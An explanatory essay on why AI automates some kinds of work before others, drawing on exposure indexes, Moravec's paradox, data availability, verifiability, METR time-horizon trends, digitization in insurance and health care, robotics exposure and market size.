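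The results change again when we compare the forecasts with job losses instead of AI use. Dominski and colleagues found that between early 2023 and early 2026 the number of workers under 30 fell by about 8 percent for each standard deviation of added exposure, while total employment in exposed occupations showed no clear change. Most of the decline came from office support and customer service, and little from the technical jobs where AI advanced most. They don't claim that AI caused the decline. If it did, Frey and Osborne's old forecast for office workers and telemarketers seems to have predicted job losses better than AI use, and programming, where AI is used most, isn't yet where it replaces the most people.

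### Moravec's paradox

All of these indexes depend on someone's judgement of what AI can do or soon will. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that they age badly because forecasters assume future AI will be a better version of current AI. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could do that left out programming, mathematics, image generation and question answering. Economists of that period called AI systems "prediction machines" shortly before those systems began to write text. Erdil also criticises Frey and Osborne for assuming that programmers must spell out every rule, which is a little unfair, since Frey and Osborne's paper describes how machines can learn from data instead.

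Erdil instead asks how hard a task is in itself, starting from Moravec's paradox. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or checkers, but could hardly match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. His explanation was that perception and movement draw on a billion years of evolution, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old.

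Erdil (2024) argues in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* that if people still do some things better than AI, their brains must have better algorithms for those things. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, which would take up about 100 terabytes at one byte each, while the human genome holds less than a gigabyte. Genes therefore can't specify what the brain knows, only its layout, instincts and way of learning, and a person learns the rest within one lifetime. By Erdil's estimates, leading AI systems already match or exceed the brain in computing power and learn from far more data, so neither explains the human advantage. Evolution would have produced better algorithms for old skills where being good greatly helped survival or reproduction, such as sight and movement.

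AI should then automate tasks early if evolution hardly optimized people for them and AI can train on far more data than a person sees in a lifetime. Erdil also suggests a rough sign of such tasks, which is that the best people are much better at them than the average person with the same training. This gap is much wider in mathematics than in walking, which nearly everyone does well. In December 2024 Erdil expected early automation of software engineering, the abstract parts of mathematics and science, novels, music and digital art, and parts of senior management, with plumbing, car repair and surgery coming later. Teaching wouldn't necessarily come late, because teaching in person requires little dexterity.

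Programming fits the forecast, but AI coding tools were already common by 2024, so it counts for little as a prediction. The forecast for science is more informative because it contradicts an existing index. Eloundou and colleagues had found that jobs requiring scientific skills were less exposed to language models. Erdil took the opposite view, arguing that evolution did not select people for scientific ability.

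The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan rejects the whole approach. In AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), he points out that nobody has tested the paradox on a fair sample of tasks. Many tasks are easy for both people and computers, such as playing tic-tac-toe, or hard for both, such as predicting stock prices, but researchers find these dull and rarely discuss them. They work on tasks that people do easily and computers don't, such as playing soccer, because they know that a solution exists. Companies work on tasks that computers do far better than people, such as searching the web, because that is profitable. Anyone who looks only at those two groups will see a paradox, even if it doesn't hold across all tasks.

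This weakens the paradox less as a guide to jobs than as a law of nature. Nobody is employed to play tic-tac-toe, and tasks that neither people nor machines can do are rarely jobs, so a list of paid work already leaves out much of what Narayanan wants to include. His example of computer vision is a stronger objection. For decades, vision was a standard example of something easy for people and hard for machines, until performance improved sharply around 2012. That breakthrough came from using graphics chips to run ideas that mainly dated from the 1980s. Robotics could change just as suddenly.

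Narayanan's objection both supports and weakens a forecast based on markets. If a task looks hard for AI partly because few people have worked on it, then funding that work can change the order, and a domain that seems out of reach today may only be unprofitable. But researchers also choose problems out of curiosity or because a solution seems within reach, and market size was not why people worked on chess. A correlation between large markets and capable AI could also arise because companies enter markets where AI already works. Automation can also take a long time even when the market is large. Narayanan notes that Waymo, the driverless-car company, began testing on public roads more than 15 years ago.

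### What AI researchers expected

Expert surveys have an advantage over the indexes because they include dates. Gruetzemacher and colleagues surveyed 203 people at three machine learning conferences in 2018. According to Epoch AI, the typical respondent thought AI could already do about 20 percent of human tasks and would be able to do about 60 percent within ten years. The ten-year forecasts ranged from 10 to 100 percent. The survey never defined what it meant for AI to be able to do a task, so even in 2028 it will be hard to judge which forecasts were right.

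Stein-Perlman and colleagues (2022) asked 738 authors of machine learning papers when AI would be able to do every task of a truck driver, a surgeon, a retail salesperson and an AI researcher. The median answer for truck drivers and salespeople was ten years, or about 2032. The median for the last occupation to be automated was 80 years. Respondents suggested that nurses, therapists, politicians, chief executives, philosophers and AI researchers would be among the hardest to automate.

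Those dates haven't arrived yet, but the predicted order already looks doubtful. Transport and retail use little AI today, while AI researchers spend much of their day on programming, analysis and writing, which are among the tasks people now most often give to AI. The respondents could still be right about whole jobs, since a job isn't fully automated until AI can do every task in it.

Some forecasts became outdated within a few years. In 2023 Frey and Osborne thought that language models might be close to their upper limit, because developers were running short of data and training was so expensive. Reasoning models and agents followed, and by Dominski and colleagues' measure the average occupation's exposure rose from 27 points with chatbots to 45 with agents. Frey and Osborne also wrote that driverless vehicles remained confined to orderly places such as harbours, mines and warehouses.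 By January 2026, as Narayanan reports, driverless cars and trucks were on public roads and some people were campaigning to ban them. Transport, which the 2013 forecast put in the first wave, may be automated after the creative and technical work that the forecast put in the second.

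## How much does the supply of data decide what AI can do?

The simplest answer is that AI can do whatever it has enough data for, and Frey and Osborne came close to saying this in 2013. *Why AI is replacing some jobs faster than others*, a more recent World Economic Forum opinion piece, uses the same idea to argue that AI is more likely to replace programmers before drivers, even though most people would call programming harder, because code is easier to collect. GitHub alone hosts over 420 million code repositories, at least 28 million of them public. The piece also puts AI adoption at 60 to 70 percent in data-rich industries and under 25 percent in data-poor ones, without giving a source.

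Here, "data" means both the records people leave when they work, which pretraining uses, and the graded attempts that reinforcement learning produces on demand. A domain can have plenty of one and little of the other.

### Recorded work

The most useful records pair a problem with its solution, and some were kept for purposes other than training AI. A code repository, for example, often holds both a bug report and the change that fixed the bug. Parliaments and international bodies publish the same text in several languages, and around 1990 IBM researchers built a French–English translator from the Canadian parliament's proceedings, which are published in both languages.

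Biologists built an unusually good archive of this kind. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Working out one shape in the laboratory can take months or years and costs roughly $100,000. In 1971 crystallographers set up the Protein Data Bank to share their results, starting with seven structures. Journals later required scientists to deposit a structure before publishing it, and by 2020 the archive held about 170,000. Each entry pairs a protein's sequence with the positions of its atoms, and anyone can download it.

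AlphaFold 2, from the AI company DeepMind, learned to predict the positions of a protein's atoms from its sequence. For a new protein, it first searches genetic databases for related sequences in other species and lines them up. If two positions in the sequence tend to change together across species, they probably touch in the folded protein, since a change in one needs a matching change in the other. A neural network passes information back and forth between this alignment and a table of every pair of positions to work out which pairs lie close together. Another part of the network turns the table into a position for every atom, and the program repeats the process several times to refine the result. During training, DeepMind compared each predicted shape with the one in the Protein Data Bank and adjusted the network to reduce the error. It also used the network to predict the structures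 of about 350,000 more proteins and added the confident predictions to the training data.

In 2020 AlphaFold 2 entered CASP, a contest to predict protein structures that laboratories have solved but not yet published. Its median score was 92.4 out of 100, and a score of about 90 is comparable to a laboratory result. Accuracy still depended on the data available for each protein. Jumper and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2021 that accuracy fell substantially for proteins with fewer than about 30 related sequences.

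The archive made this progress possible, but beyond some point better methods counted for more than extra entries. The first AlphaFold had done much worse in the 2018 contest, and the Protein Data Bank grew by less than a fifth between the two contests, so most of the improvement came from a better design. Ahdritz and colleagues later trained an open copy of AlphaFold 2 on about 1,000 protein chains, under 1 percent of the usual number, and it roughly matched the first AlphaFold.

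Success stories also can't show how much data matters on its own, because money and talent tend to go to the same fields. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) come closer to isolating the effect of data in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, a study of Chinese facial recognition firms. Some of these firms process street camera video for the police and can use the video, or algorithms they train on it, in products for shops and other private customers. But a police contract may also bring money, reputation and connections, so comparing firms with and without contracts would reveal little about the effect of the data.

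Beraja and colleagues therefore compared firms that all had police contracts. They called a contract data-rich if it came from an area whose government had bought more high-resolution cameras than the median area, and data-scarce otherwise. Over three years, a data-rich contract led a firm to release about two more commercial products than a data-scarce one. Firms with data-rich contracts also released more government software, so they weren't simply moving staff from government work to commercial work. Before the contracts, the two groups had released software at similar rates.

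This is good evidence that data can cause firms to develop new products. But it covers only one industry and counts all the software that firms registered, including any that was inaccurate or unused. The data also existed only because the police wanted surveillance, so demand influenced the supply of data.

### Feedback on demand

Reinforcement learning with checkable answers doesn't need a record of someone doing the work. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek described a model that improved at mathematics in this way without first studying worked solutions. For each question the model wrote 16 answers, and a program checked each one against the known result. In a simplified version, a right answer earns a reward *r* of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. Training then compares each answer's reward with the rest of its group:

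$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here std is the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary. Training makes the steps in an answer more likely if *A* is positive and less likely if it is negative. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an *A* of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The share of problems that DeepSeek's model solved on a single try in an American mathematics competition rose from 16 percent to 71 percent.

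If all 16 of the model's answers to a question are wrong, none is better than the average and the model learns nothing from that question. To learn from practice, the model must already succeed occasionally, and it usually gets that initial ability from recorded text. Practice therefore tends to extend the lead of domains that started with good records.

The AI researcher Jason Wei generalised from such results in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Wei argues that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Wei lists five conditions that make a task verifiable. The table applies them to writing a function that merges two calendars, checked by 40 automatic tests, and to recommending a diet for long-term health.

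| Condition | Coding task with tests | Diet recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is | Mostly met, if the tests capture what the user wants | Partly met; people value long life, weight loss and enjoyment differently |
| Fast: checking takes seconds | Met | Not met; effects on health can take years to appear |
| Scalable: many solutions can be checked at once | Met; thousands of attempts can run in parallel | Hardly met; every diet needs its own large group of volunteers |
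| Low noise: the check closely tracks quality | Met if the tests are thorough | Not met; people stray from diets and fall ill for other reasons |
| Continuous reward: solutions can be ranked | Partly met; the share of tests passed is a rough ranking | Partly met; weight and blood pressure allow a ranking but are only part of health |

PREDIMED, a Spanish trial of the Mediterranean diet, shows how much time and work a single check can take. It followed 7,447 people for almost five years, and in 2018 the researchers retracted the main paper and reanalysed the data because of errors in how they had assigned some people to diets. A developer could get faster feedback by rewarding a model for recommending diets that lower cholesterol within a month, but a diet can lower cholesterol while doing harm in other ways.

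Wei points out that work done in advance, such as writing an answer key or a thorough set of tests, can make a task's results much easier to verify from then on. Companies can therefore make a domain easier to train on by paying for such tests.

Wei's main evidence for the law is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed, nearly all of which are easy to verify. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because, as Wei notes, benchmarks that are hard to verify tend not to become popular, so progress on other kinds of work could easily go unrecorded. Better evidence comes from Google's AlphaEvolve, which proposes programs, scores them automatically and develops the best ones further. It found new solutions to problems such as packing 11 hexagons into the smallest possible larger hexagon, even though no record of the best answer existed for it to imitate.

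### Slower or only later?

If AI learns best from work it can check, other work may improve at the same pace a few years behind, or it may improve more slowly and fall further behind every year. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has the best data on this. Its measure is the time horizon, the length of task, timed on skilled people, that a model completes half the time. METR estimates it by fitting a curve:

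$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

Here *h* is the model's time horizon, *t* is how long the task takes a person and *β* is how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. With METR's typical *β* of 0.6, a model succeeds on 50 percent of tasks whose length equals its horizon, 35 percent of tasks twice that length and 23 percent of tasks four times that length.

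METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the comparison to nine existing benchmarks. In software, competition mathematics and science questions, the best models of early 2025 had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, doubling every two to six months. When models had to operate websites and desktop programs, their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but were growing at a similar rate. A 50-fold gap is between five and six doublings, so at four months per doubling, computer use was just under two years behind the other domains.

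Tesla's self-driving software improved more slowly, with its horizon doubling only about every 20 months. In that time, a horizon that doubles every four months grows 32-fold. The comparison is rough because METR used a different measure for driving, based on how long the software runs between failures. Even so, Tesla's customers have driven billions of miles in cars that can record, so driving doesn't fit the simple claim that more data means faster progress. Driving is short of the right data, since some kinds of accident, as the World Economic Forum piece notes, are so rare that a system can hardly train for them.

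METR warned that its benchmarks favoured AI, because tasks that are easy to run and score are also easy for AI to practise. The benchmarks also left out most of the skills needed for management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that METR's horizons for mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

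Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update also covers work that calls for judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Yet METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". These findings are hard to reconcile, though a design can presumably meet a minimum standard without being useful. The ratings show improvement on work that is hard to check, but two ratings a year apart can't show how fast it is happening. METR's Matt Putz expects such trends to remain difficult to establish.

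Some other evidence suggests that AI is improving more slowly at work that is harder to check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found no speed-up on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems that models must solve without outside tools, a setup on which developers had not focused their reinforcement learning. But Epoch had only about a year of earlier WeirdML results, too few to rule out a speed-up. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the work as a whole than when a program scores it.

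Results inside AI companies are similarly uneven. OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, according to figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026). They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of a trained model. Both kinds of task are software work, so even a domain with plenty of code has parts that AI does poorly.

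*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of tasks that AI agents complete inside OpenAI and Google with METR-style time horizons estimated from the models' general benchmark scores. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Part of the gap may be error in Naam's estimates, since METR did not measure these horizons directly. But a gap this large makes it risky to predict how AI will perform on ordinary work from how it performs on automatically graded tasks.

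Automation seems likely to come later, rather than progress more slowly, for work that developers can make checkable with some effort, such as using a website. Progress is more likely to be slower where results take months or years to appear, as with diets or the choice of a research direction, because a model can't learn from an outcome that hasn't happened yet.

### Plenty of images, poor perception

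The amount of data does not fully explain how well AI sees, because models still misread pictures that people find easy, even though the internet holds billions of photographs. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Errors of visual perception caused 73 percent of the wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path, at 31 percent, and miscounting, at 23 percent.

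Some of this comes from the choice of questions. Images appear in 58 percent of them, and Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. The results therefore don't show how often AI misreads an ordinary photograph. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. But people and models struggle with different things. On a larger set of candidate questions, people were most accurate on vision and least accurate on mathematics and algorithms, while models showed the reverse. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate set of 2,876 visual questions that are easy for people, also found consistent weaknesses in models.

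A plausible explanation is that most photographs don't come with the information a model would need. A picture of breakfast might be captioned "Sunday with the family", with no mention of how many mugs are on the table. When computer vision improved sharply around 2012, researchers had ImageNet, a collection of millions of photographs that paid workers had sorted into categories. Models trained on it learned to name what was in a picture, which is a different skill from counting objects or following an arrow.

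The same questions are a problem for Wei's law. Counting mugs meets most of its five conditions, since anyone can check the number in a second and people agree on the answer. Developers may not yet have trained much on such tasks, and recent progress supports this explanation. Kelly and colleagues measured how often a model answers four closely related questions, each asked four times, without a mistake. On vision, Anthropic's Claude Fable went from 31 percent in version 5.1 to 62 percent in version 5.2, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reached 90 percent. Ease of checking may show where AI can improve quickly once companies try, but not what they will try first.

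### The missing record of movement

Robots have very little recorded work to learn from. Text on the internet describes how to fold a shirt, but it doesn't contain the forces and finger positions involved. In 2025 the roboticist Ken Goldberg estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train large language models, and he called the shortfall in robot data a "100,000-year data gap". A person reading 240 words a minute without stopping would read about 126 million words a year, or about 12.6 trillion words in 100,000 years.

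By comparison, the robotics company Generalist AI said in November 2025 that it had 270,000 hours (about 31 years) of recordings of objects being handled, and was adding 10,000 hours a week. At that pace it would need nearly 1,700 years to collect 100,000 years of data. The comparison is crude, since an hour of video and movement contains far more detail than an hour of reading, and a robot that folds laundry doesn't need most of what is on the internet. Still, the gap is too large for one company to close soon by collecting data faster.

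Companies and laboratories are trying several ways to get more robot data. In teleoperation, a person steers a robot through a task while software records the movements, which gives good data but takes as long as the task. Other teams put cameras on people's heads or sensors in their hands and record them doing chores. Simulation is much cheaper and has worked well for walking, but cloth, liquids and soft bodies are difficult to simulate accurately. Laboratories have also shared data through the Open X-Embodiment project, which pooled more than a million recordings from 22 types of robot in 2023. In tests at laboratories with little data of their own, a model trained on the pool succeeded about 50 percent more often than the methods those laboratories had developed for their own robots.

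Goldberg recommends using conventional engineering to make robots useful now, so that they collect data while they work. He co-founded a company that sells parcel-sorting robots and collects data this way, so he has a commercial interest in the approach. It would also favor tasks that simple robots can already do, such as sorting parcels, over tasks like helping someone out of bed.

### Skills that carry over between domains

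A domain's own data is an imperfect guide to what AI will be able to do there, because general models don't learn each domain separately. In 2017 Johnson, Schuster and colleagues at Google trained one translation system on English paired with Portuguese and English paired with Spanish. It could then translate Portuguese directly into Spanish, although its training data contained no Portuguese–Spanish examples. It scored about 25 on BLEU, a measure of similarity to human translations, while a system trained on that language pair scored 31.5. Adding a little Portuguese–Spanish text closed the gap.

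General ability can even beat specialised training. In 2023 Nori and colleagues at Microsoft carefully prompted GPT-4, OpenAI's general model, and it answered 90 percent of a set of medical licensing questions correctly. Google's Med-PaLM 2, which was tuned for medicine, had scored 86.5 percent. However, general training text includes many medical textbooks and articles, so the result is better evidence of how general models perform on medical exams than of how well they would examine patients.

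Other experiments found smaller benefits. In *To Code, or Not To Code?* (2024), Aryabumi and colleagues pretrained models with and without code. Adding code improved reasoning about ordinary language by up to 8 percent, but made the models 12 times better at programming. In 2025 Huan and colleagues tested more than 20 models that had received extra training in reasoning, and found that most of those that did well in mathematics gained little in other areas. In their controlled comparison, which used only mathematics problems, the gains from reinforcement learning carried over well to other areas, while training models to imitate worked solutions often made them worse in those areas.

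Better reasoning doesn't necessarily improve perception. When Kelly and colleagues let Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reason for longer, its reliability score rose by 42 points on mathematics and algorithms but by only 3 on vision.

In robotics, transfer seems to help more with understanding than with movement. Google DeepMind's RT-2 (2023) learned from web text and images as well as robot recordings. When told to pick up the extinct animal, it chose a toy dinosaur, though no robot recording had taught it which animals were extinct. It succeeded 62 percent of the time in unfamiliar situations, versus 32 percent for its predecessor. But its developers reported that it learned no new movements from the web and could only find new uses for those in its robot data. A home care robot built like this might understand a request for help with a bath, but it would still need recordings of how to lift a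 person safely.

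## Why does work that is already digital come first?

Insurance claims are fairly easy to hand to an AI agent because each one arrives as files and ends in a payment and a letter that software can send. Insurers keep their claim files private, which limits what language models can learn about claims in training. But the model behind the agent learned to read, compare and calculate from other text, and the agent gets the facts of the claim when it starts work. If claims were not digitized, the agent would be limited in what it could see and do, however well its model was trained.

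### Two jobs from one burst pipe

Suppose a pipe bursts under a kitchen sink. The owner calls a plumber and later files an insurance claim for the damaged floor. The claim is small, and the insurer already works on computers. The table splits the plumber's job and the insurer's job into six steps each.

| Step | Insurance claim | What an agent needs | Plumbing repair | What an agent needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
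| 1 | Read the owner's form and photos | Access to the files | Take the call and book a visit | Phone software and a calendar |
| 2 | Check that the policy covers burst pipes | Access to the policy database | Bring tools and parts | A person on site |
| 3 | Look for signs of fraud | Past claims, plus a new record of what experienced staff find suspicious | Find the leak and shut off the water | A person on site, and ideally a new plan of the pipes |
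| 4 | Work out the cost | A price list | Replace the damaged pipe | A person on site |
| 5 | Ask for missing documents | Email | Turn the water on and look for drips | A person on site |
| 6 | Pay or refuse | Permission to use the payment system | Send the invoice | Billing software |

One step of the claim needs a new record, but none needs new equipment or a visit. A large or doubtful claim would need a visit, though, to inspect the floor. Four of the six steps of the repair need either a person in the kitchen or new equipment, namely a robot that can work under a sink. An agent could already do the plumber's booking and invoicing, which fits the earlier finding that building firms probably use AI mostly in the office.

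A new ability also spreads faster in digital work. Once an insurer has an AI agent that can settle small claims, it can run thousands of copies by renting more computing power. But a company with a robot that can fix pipes still has to build, deliver and maintain a robot for every plumber it wants to replace.

### Sectors that already used software

If digitization matters this much, AI should arrive first in sectors that already use a lot of software, and those sectors should keep their lead as AI changes. In *Execution and Evaluation*, the economist Gan (2026) compares AI use across 19 US sectors. In 2017, according to a Census survey, the share of firms using AI ranged from 1.5 percent in agriculture to 7.1 percent in information. The 2017 shares have a correlation of 0.89 with those for 2025–26.

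Nineteen sectors are few, but enough to show that the link is strong. If we treat them as a random sample, the 95 percent confidence interval for the correlation is

$$\tanh\left(\operatorname{artanh}(0.89) \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{19-3}}\right)$$

or about 0.73 to 0.96. The result depends more on how AI use is counted. When Gan used the share of employees who worked at AI-using firms in 2017, the correlation with later use fell to 0.32. That measure mostly reflects a few large firms in retail, transportation and manufacturing, and it closely tracks the use of robots.

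The sample is far too small to show why the same sectors stayed ahead. Across sectors, AI use in 2017 correlated at 0.92 with the use of cloud computing and at 0.90 with that of specialized software. Squaring 0.92 gives about 0.85, so only about 15 percent of the variation in AI use between sectors is independent of cloud use. To separate AI use from cloud use, a researcher would need sectors that use one heavily and the other little, and there are hardly any.

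Gan found that jobs that mostly produce things, such as drafts or code, grew more slowly between 2022 and 2025 in sectors where more firms had used AI in 2017. When Gan added cloud computing and specialized software to the same calculation, the slower growth was associated with software, and the estimate for AI changed sign and was too imprecise to support much of a conclusion. Changes credited to AI in these sectors may therefore be effects of ordinary software.

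Still, AI changed a great deal between 2017 and 2025. Dominski and colleagues found that an occupation's exposure to the older machine learning doesn't predict whether its workers use generative AI. The sectors' steady ranking therefore probably comes from lasting features of their firms, not from old and new AI being good at the same tasks. Software is an obvious candidate, but the leading sectors also tend to have well-paid, highly educated staff.

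### Knowledge that nobody has written down

A company can do all its work on screen and still lack the information an agent needs. Anthropic gives two examples in its September 2025 report. An agent reorganizing part of a program can read all the code, because programmers keep it in one place. An agent planning how to sell to an important customer needs the customer database, but also what account managers and marketers know but have never written down.

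Anthropic measured how much text businesses sent to Claude through the API for each type of task, and how much Claude wrote in reply. Claude generally wrote longer replies for more complex tasks. Across tasks, 1 percent more input went with 0.38 percent more output, so a task with ten times as much input had about 2.4 times as much output. Customers pay for the text they send, so they have a reason to send only what Claude needs. Anthropic concludes that access to information may limit complex uses more than the model's ability does.

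This evidence is indirect. Length is a crude measure of complexity, and the records include only tasks where a company had managed to supply the information, so they can't show how many projects failed because nobody could find the right documents. But the explanation fits programming's early lead, since programmers had gathered their work in shared repositories long before AI could use it. Other firms may have to pay to organize their work in the same way before an agent is much use to them.

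### Paying doctors to go digital

American health care is a better test of cause and effect, because the government paid for digitization long before today's AI existed. A 2009 law, the HITECH Act, offered hospitals and doctors extra Medicare and Medicaid payments for using electronic health records. The payments eventually exceeded $30 billion. Between 2008 and 2015, the share of general hospitals with at least a basic electronic record rose from 9 to 84 percent.

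The payments seem to have caused much of this increase. Adler-Milstein and Jha (2017) compared eligible hospitals with ineligible ones, such as psychiatric and rehabilitation hospitals. Annual growth in adoption rose from 3.2 to 14.2 percentage points at eligible hospitals and from 0.1 to 3.3 points at the others.

Electronic records also gave doctors a lot of typing. Sinsky and colleagues (2016) watched doctors at work and found that they spent nearly two hours on records and desk work for every hour with patients. AI note-taking takes over part of this. A phone records the visit, software turns speech into text, and a language model drafts a note for the doctor to correct and sign. Tierney and colleagues (2024) reported that 3,442 doctors at the Permanente Medical Group in Northern California used such a tool in about 303,000 visits during ten weeks in late 2023 and early 2024.

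The subsidy is strong evidence that public money can digitize a sector, but weaker evidence that digitization led to AI adoption. Note-taking tools spread more than a decade after the law, once language models were good enough, and a doctor with paper files could still use one by printing its notes. Nursing homes couldn't get the payments and now use AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices. This fits the digitization explanation, but nursing homes also do more hands-on work, which could also explain the gap. Within the doctor's visit, AI took over the part that already ended up in software, while doctors still examine the patient.

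### When digital work is still too hard

AI has not quickly taken over even freelance projects that clients send and receive as files, so digitization alone is not enough. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents on 240 such projects in areas such as architecture, game development, video and data analysis. Most were past work samples from freelancers. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. Each agent received the client's brief and files, and three people judged whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least as good as the professional's.

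In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. The agents did best at editing audio, making images, writing reports and coding interactive charts. Overall, nearly half of their work was poor, over a third was incomplete, and 18 percent included corrupted or unusable files. In one failure, a video lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. Mazeika and colleagues found that agents often couldn't check their own work, especially when that meant looking at a building plan or playing a game.

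By July 2026 the success rate had risen quickly to 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Better equipment accounts for some of the gain, since the agents by then had a desktop with over 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project and a second agent to criticize drafts. The work was already digital, so agents could do far more of it with better models and software, without new machines or visits. In November Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced further improvements in coding, reasoning and vision, which agents need to check drawings and animations.

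Digital work can still be hard to check automatically. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opened the files and compared them as a client would. It ranked the models in almost the same order as human judges did, but it passed 17.9 percent of the projects by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while the human judges passed 6.3 percent. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to redesign a bathroom and supply realistic pictures of it. It made an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was misshapen. A judge would have to open the 3D model in the right program to notice, and AI agents are still bad at operating such programs.

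Agents did not fail more often on projects that took people longer, although they did in METR's tests. AI still could not transcribe music in July, though a skilled musician can do it quickly. Yet models took only a few minutes to finish some coding and digital art that takes people hours. Task length may predict difficulty well within software but poorly across digital work as a whole.

Mazeika and colleagues also excluded remote work that involves talking to the client, working in a team or waiting a long time for results. An agent could therefore score 100 percent and still be unable to replace a project manager or a tutor. The score also measures what agents can do rather than whether they are used in practice, since no client was waiting for the work.

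Epoch AI's tests on its own office work include more of this context. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models jobs that required gathering information and using tools, such as graphic design and research planning. The best two models earned 65 percent of the available marks on average, but a client or employer may have no use for work that is two-thirds right. A month later, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

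Even when AI can do a digital task, people may not use AI for it. In March 2026 Anthropic estimated that language models could in theory do 94 percent of the tasks in computing and mathematical occupations, but that people's use of Claude covered only 33 percent. The second figure leaves out the use of other companies' models, so the real gap is probably smaller.

### Robots and the work that isn't digital

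AI can reach work such as the plumbing repair only through a machine that moves. Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026), in *How exposed is work to robotics?*, estimate which occupations such machines could affect. They drew up a list of 16 robot capabilities, such as grasping objects and moving over rough ground, from 78 documents. A language model then rated how closely each capability relates to each of the 52 human abilities in O\*NET, such as manual dexterity. Adding up an ability's ratings gives *R*, and an occupation's exposure is the weighted average

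$$\text{Exposure} = \frac{\sum_a w_a R_a}{\sum_a w_a}$$

where *w* is larger for abilities that the occupation needs more. If a job needed only two abilities, one with an *R* of 12 and a weight of 0.6 and the other with an *R* of 4 and a weight of 0.2, its exposure would be (7.2 + 0.8) / 0.8, or 10. The researchers then rescaled the scores so that the average occupation has 0 and one standard deviation is 1.

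Exposure to robots is almost the reverse of exposure to AI software. Construction and mining occupations, which include plumbers, score 1.12 for robots and −1.33 for AI. Business and financial occupations, which include claims adjusters, score −1.03 for robots and 1.19 for AI. Across 22 groups of occupations, the two rankings have a correlation of −0.93. This is partly because both indexes average over the same list of abilities, so more weight on a job's physical abilities leaves less for its mental ones.

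Tests of language models give more direct evidence. Sartor and colleagues cite results from Mertens and colleagues (2026), who estimated how many tasks in each group a language model could speed up by at least 10 percent, then had experienced workers judge its answers on some of them. Workers found between 50 and 69 percent of the answers good enough, depending on the group. The share of tasks that a model could speed up varied more, by a factor of five. Multiplying the two shares suggests that models could complete 12 percent of construction and mining tasks and 52 percent of computing tasks. Most of that difference comes from how many tasks a model can speed up, rather than from worse answers on construction and mining tasks.

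The robot index is an upper bound, since it leaves out cost, safety rules and whether the robots exist yet. Sewing machine operators have the second-highest score of 774 occupations, although cloth is among the hardest materials for robots to handle. Healthcare support, which includes nursing assistants, scores about average for robots (0.00) and below average for AI (−0.36), so hands-on care isn't near the top of either ranking.

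## How do market size and market structure steer AI?

Whether anyone builds a robot that can sew, or an agent that can handle important customers, depends partly on what it would earn. In 1966 Jacob Schmookler argued that invention "is largely an economic activity", and from 1998 Daron Acemoglu developed a theory called directed technical change, in which companies decide which kinds of technology to invent, as well as how much to spend, and favour the kinds they expect to be most profitable. Applied to AI, the theory predicts that developers will start with work that costs employers a lot of money.

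### What drug companies did as Americans aged

The theory is hard to test because good products, including AI tools, create their own markets. Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, avoided this problem by studying drugs. They worked out which age groups used each category of drug, held those usage patterns fixed, and calculated how each category's potential market changed as the population aged and incomes rose. As the baby boomers grew older, the potential market shrank for drugs taken mostly by young people and grew for those taken mostly by middle-aged people. Later drug discoveries could not have changed how many baby boomers were born, so any link between market size and new drugs should run from the market to the drugs.

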